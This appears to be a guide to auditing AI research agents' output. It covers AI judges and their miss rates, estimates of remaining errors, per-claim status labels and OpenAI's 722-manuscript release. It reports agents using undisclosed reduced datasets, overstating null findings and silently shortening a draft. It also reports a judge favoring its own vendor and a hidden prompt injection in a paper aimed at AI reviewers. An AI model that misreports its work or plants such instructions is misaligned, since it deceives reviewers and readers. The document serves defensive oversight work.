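| Convenient benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The judge was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when given all the material. Newer judges should do better in both cases, but no judge can find a discarded run from a paper that doesn't mention it.

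The false alarms are still a problem. If one project in ten had leakage, this judge would flag about 28 of every 100 projects, and only 8 of those would have leakage. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, since the researchers made sure they were visible in the logs.

Shah presented the work at a research integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he said the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. That claim is stronger than the preprint's, which describes undisclosed use of synthetic or reduced datasets. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and pointed out that such systems already come with warnings about human oversight.

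The study of 936 agents mentioned in the first section supports the same conclusion. Over 12 weeks, each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication. Times Higher Education reports that the agents' papers scored higher than recent human preprints in a blind comparison, both on experimental rigor and on how well their claims matched the evidence. But the agents overstated null findings, and they overlooked errors in their code when the evaluation relied on the text alone. In the final week, one laboratory's agents started their own journal, where running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed, though the article doesn't give the number.

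The agents in that study also often retracted mistaken claims in their shared chat rooms before publication. Reviewers should be able to read such messages, because a finished paper may still contain a claim that the agent withdrew earlier.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern, since Claude Code's review scores fell once reviewers could open the code and logs.

An operator should give the reviewer the paper, frozen plan, attempt record, code, logs, result files and agent's transcript. The attempt record is the most important of these for detecting post-hoc selection.

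### How far to trust an AI judge

Two judges can disagree about what counts as a pass even when they have all the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran a second judge, a model from a different vendor, on 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*, using the benchmark's own instructions and grading code. It passed twice as many papers as the first judge.

The two judges did rank the agents the same way when Alfaqeeh and colleagues grouped them by vendor. This is some evidence against favoritism by the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, which had given the best marks to agents from its own vendor, but 30 papers are too few to rule it out. For now, an operator can use one judge to compare two drafts, but "passed AI review" means little unless the report names the judge and the pass rule.

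Four precautions help.

1. **Use a judge from a different vendor than the agent's.** Language models can recognize their own writing and tend to prefer it. The judge also has to be good, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite evidence that a reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. The reviewer in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* came from another model family.
2. **Ask for each verdict several times.** Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of clearing a faulty claim. If it has to clear the claim in at least three of four independent attempts, the chance falls to 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 2.7%. As with the proof of the Manin constant conjecture, repetition doesn't help if the judge has a blind spot.
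3. **Plant errors and count how many the judge finds.** This measures its miss rate on the operator's own kind of work.
4. **Have a person check a random sample of what the judge cleared.** Planted errors can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a good setup for the third step. The researchers extracted 50 claims from each agent's report, corrupted some of them, and gave them to an auditing agent with the research files. The auditor worked in a fresh, read-only environment without network access or memory of earlier sessions. Because the researchers knew which claims were corrupted, a program could score the audit.

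Instructions hidden in a paper can also sway the judge. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review" inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the color of the graph. A journal published the paper and later retracted it. A research agent could do the same to raise its score. Operators should search the source files for text that a human reader can't see and remove it before the judge starts.

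### Estimating the errors that the judge missed

Suppose an agent's report makes 230 claims. The operator adds 20 false claims to a copy and gives the copy to the judge. The judge flags 15 of the 20 planted claims and 30 of the 230 original ones. A person checks those 30 and confirms that 24 are wrong.

The judge caught 15/20 = 75% of the planted errors. If it catches real errors at the same rate, the report contains about

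24 / 0.75 = 32 errors,

so the judge missed eight. With only 20 planted errors, this is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 51% to 91%, which means the judge could have missed anywhere from 2 to 23.

The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose half of the planted errors were altered digits and half were real numbers from the wrong run. The judge found nine of the ten altered digits but only six of the ten misattributed numbers. If 6 of the 24 confirmed errors are wrong digits and 18 are misattributions, the total is

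6 / 0.9 + 18 / 0.6 = 37,

and the judge missed 13 rather than 8. Operators should therefore plant the kinds of errors that their agents actually make. Altered digits are easy to produce, but misattributions are far more common in agents' papers.

The random sample gives a second estimate. The judge cleared 200 of the original claims. If a person checks 40 of these and finds two that are wrong, the estimate is that about 5% of the cleared claims, or ten, are wrong. The upper end of the 95% interval is 17%, or 34 claims. Both methods suggest that roughly ten errors remain, though neither can rule out 20.

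### A status line for each claim

A reader also needs to know which checks each claim has passed. The word "verified" could mean that a program recalculated the average, that Lean accepted a proof or that another agent approved the paper, so a short status line under each main claim is clearer. The table shows how these lines might read in the running example if somebody had done all the checks.

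| Status | What the claim needs | Matching wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Nothing beyond an accurate report | "The recipe also beat a well-tuned baseline by 0.6 points. This comparison was not in the plan." |
| Confirmed | A plan frozen in advance, and new data or seeds | "In a preregistered test with 29 new seeds per method, the recipe beat the usual method by 1.2 points." |
| Reproduced | A repeat by someone other than the author, and what they worked from | "A second agent rebuilt the code from the methods section and measured a gain of 1.1 points." |
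| Machine-checked | The name of the formal theorem, its axioms, and a person's comparison with the statement in the paper | "Lean accepts the theorem on majority votes, using only its standard axioms. A person has compared the two statements." |
| Novelty searched | The date, the indexes and the closest earlier work | "A search of two indexes on December 5, 2026 found no earlier statement of this theorem." |

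A claim can have several of these labels or none. If it has none, the line should read "unchecked", because readers tend to assume that somebody has checked anything a well-known laboratory publishes.

These labels don't form a ranking. The exploratory result in the first row is more useful than the confirmed one in the second because it uses a well-tuned baseline, which makes the comparison fairer. To confirm the exploratory result, the agent could freeze a plan for that comparison and run it on new seeds.

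The status line should also name any unchecked result that the claim relies on. Suppose a proof's own reasoning has a 95% chance of being correct, and it uses two other results that each have an independent 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all three are correct is 0.95³, or about 86%.

Calling a paper "machine-checked" can mislead if its Lean proof differs from the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has confirmed the theorem, but this isn't evidence for the argument in the paper.

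OpenAI had given more precise labels a month earlier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file in the company's August release that lists twelve main results, each with the name of its Lean theorem, its location and the axioms used. Anyone checking the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file marks the review status as "agent-reviewed", which distinguishes it from peer review.

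### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

According to the repository, the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results had been released without full verification.

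*OpenAI Math* (2026), a guide on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, puts a "Lean" badge on each family of papers that has a formal proof. The Unique Games family has a badge, but it contains at least four papers with different theorems. Readers have to open the Lean documentation to find out which theorems the computer checked. A status line for each theorem would make this unnecessary.

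OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it wants the results to enable further progress in mathematics. It published its estimates of the computing used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and promised more Lean proofs. Infobae reports that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

OpenAI had also consulted AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had asked companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and not to use breakthroughs as marketing. OpenAI followed only some of this advice. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company disclosed neither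 the prompts nor the name of the model.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, found seven relevant, and said only one was formally verified. Another number theorist found it overwhelming to read even the list of abstracts, which was about 40 pages long.

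Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The company released the results it considered significant and said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a number most announcements leave out. With a list of the failures, mathematicians would also know which problems are still worth their time.

The strongest objection is that checking would take too much of specialists' time. If half of the manuscripts each took a specialist one week, that half alone would take one person about seven years, and many manuscripts would take longer than a week. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Its agents took only weeks to produce drafts and proofs that the researchers expected to spend months reviewing, and the researchers released the output unedited.

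Although others objected, Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release began a new era for mathematics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at credited earlier work better than before.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing a set of 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti says OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

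Seventeen of 722 is only 2.4%, but this is mostly because so little had been checked. OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI preprints mentioned earlier, which came from this release. If they had been a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least three quarters of the manuscripts contained a mistake. But Liu, whose group helped build OSVerify, doesn't say how the group chose them. The preprints' main conclusions also held up after revision.

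OpenAI's system for corrections is sensible because it lets anyone who has built on a manuscript see what changed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each correction becomes a new version and earlier versions stay public.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with its next Millennium Prize problem. In late October it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private until a committee of five physicists was convinced it was correct. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians criticized this secrecy too. In both cases, OpenAI should have published early with a clear status for every theorem, starting with the ones Lean had checked. Specialists could then have relied on the checked results immediately and chosen which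 of the others were worth their time.

### Disclosure rules

Operators who submit an agent's work for publication also have to follow the venue's disclosure rules. Since January 2023, arXiv, the main server for preprints in mathematics and computer science, has asked authors to report significant use of generative AI. It doesn't accept AI systems as authors, and every author is responsible for the whole paper. *Nature* ruled out AI authors in the same month and asks researchers to document their use of language models. ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model in submissions to its 2026 conference. Venues revise these rules often, so operators should read the current version before each submission.

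Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints on arXiv in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April. In 6% of preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

A reviewer can't tell what to check from a sentence such as "the authors used AI tools". Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require and audit the full logs and code for research by autonomous agents. An operator can supply these without waiting for a rule.

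The disclosure in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) is a good model. It names each agent, with its version and the date the researchers switched to a newer one, and lists what the agents did, from proposing experiments to drafting analyses. It then describes the checks. The researchers preregistered every experiment before opening its seeds, tried every analysis script on positive and negative controls, and had a program compare every reported number with the logs. Finally, it describes two errors that these checks caught: a statistic that included decisions it should have left out, and an agent's draft that had silently shortened the manuscript.
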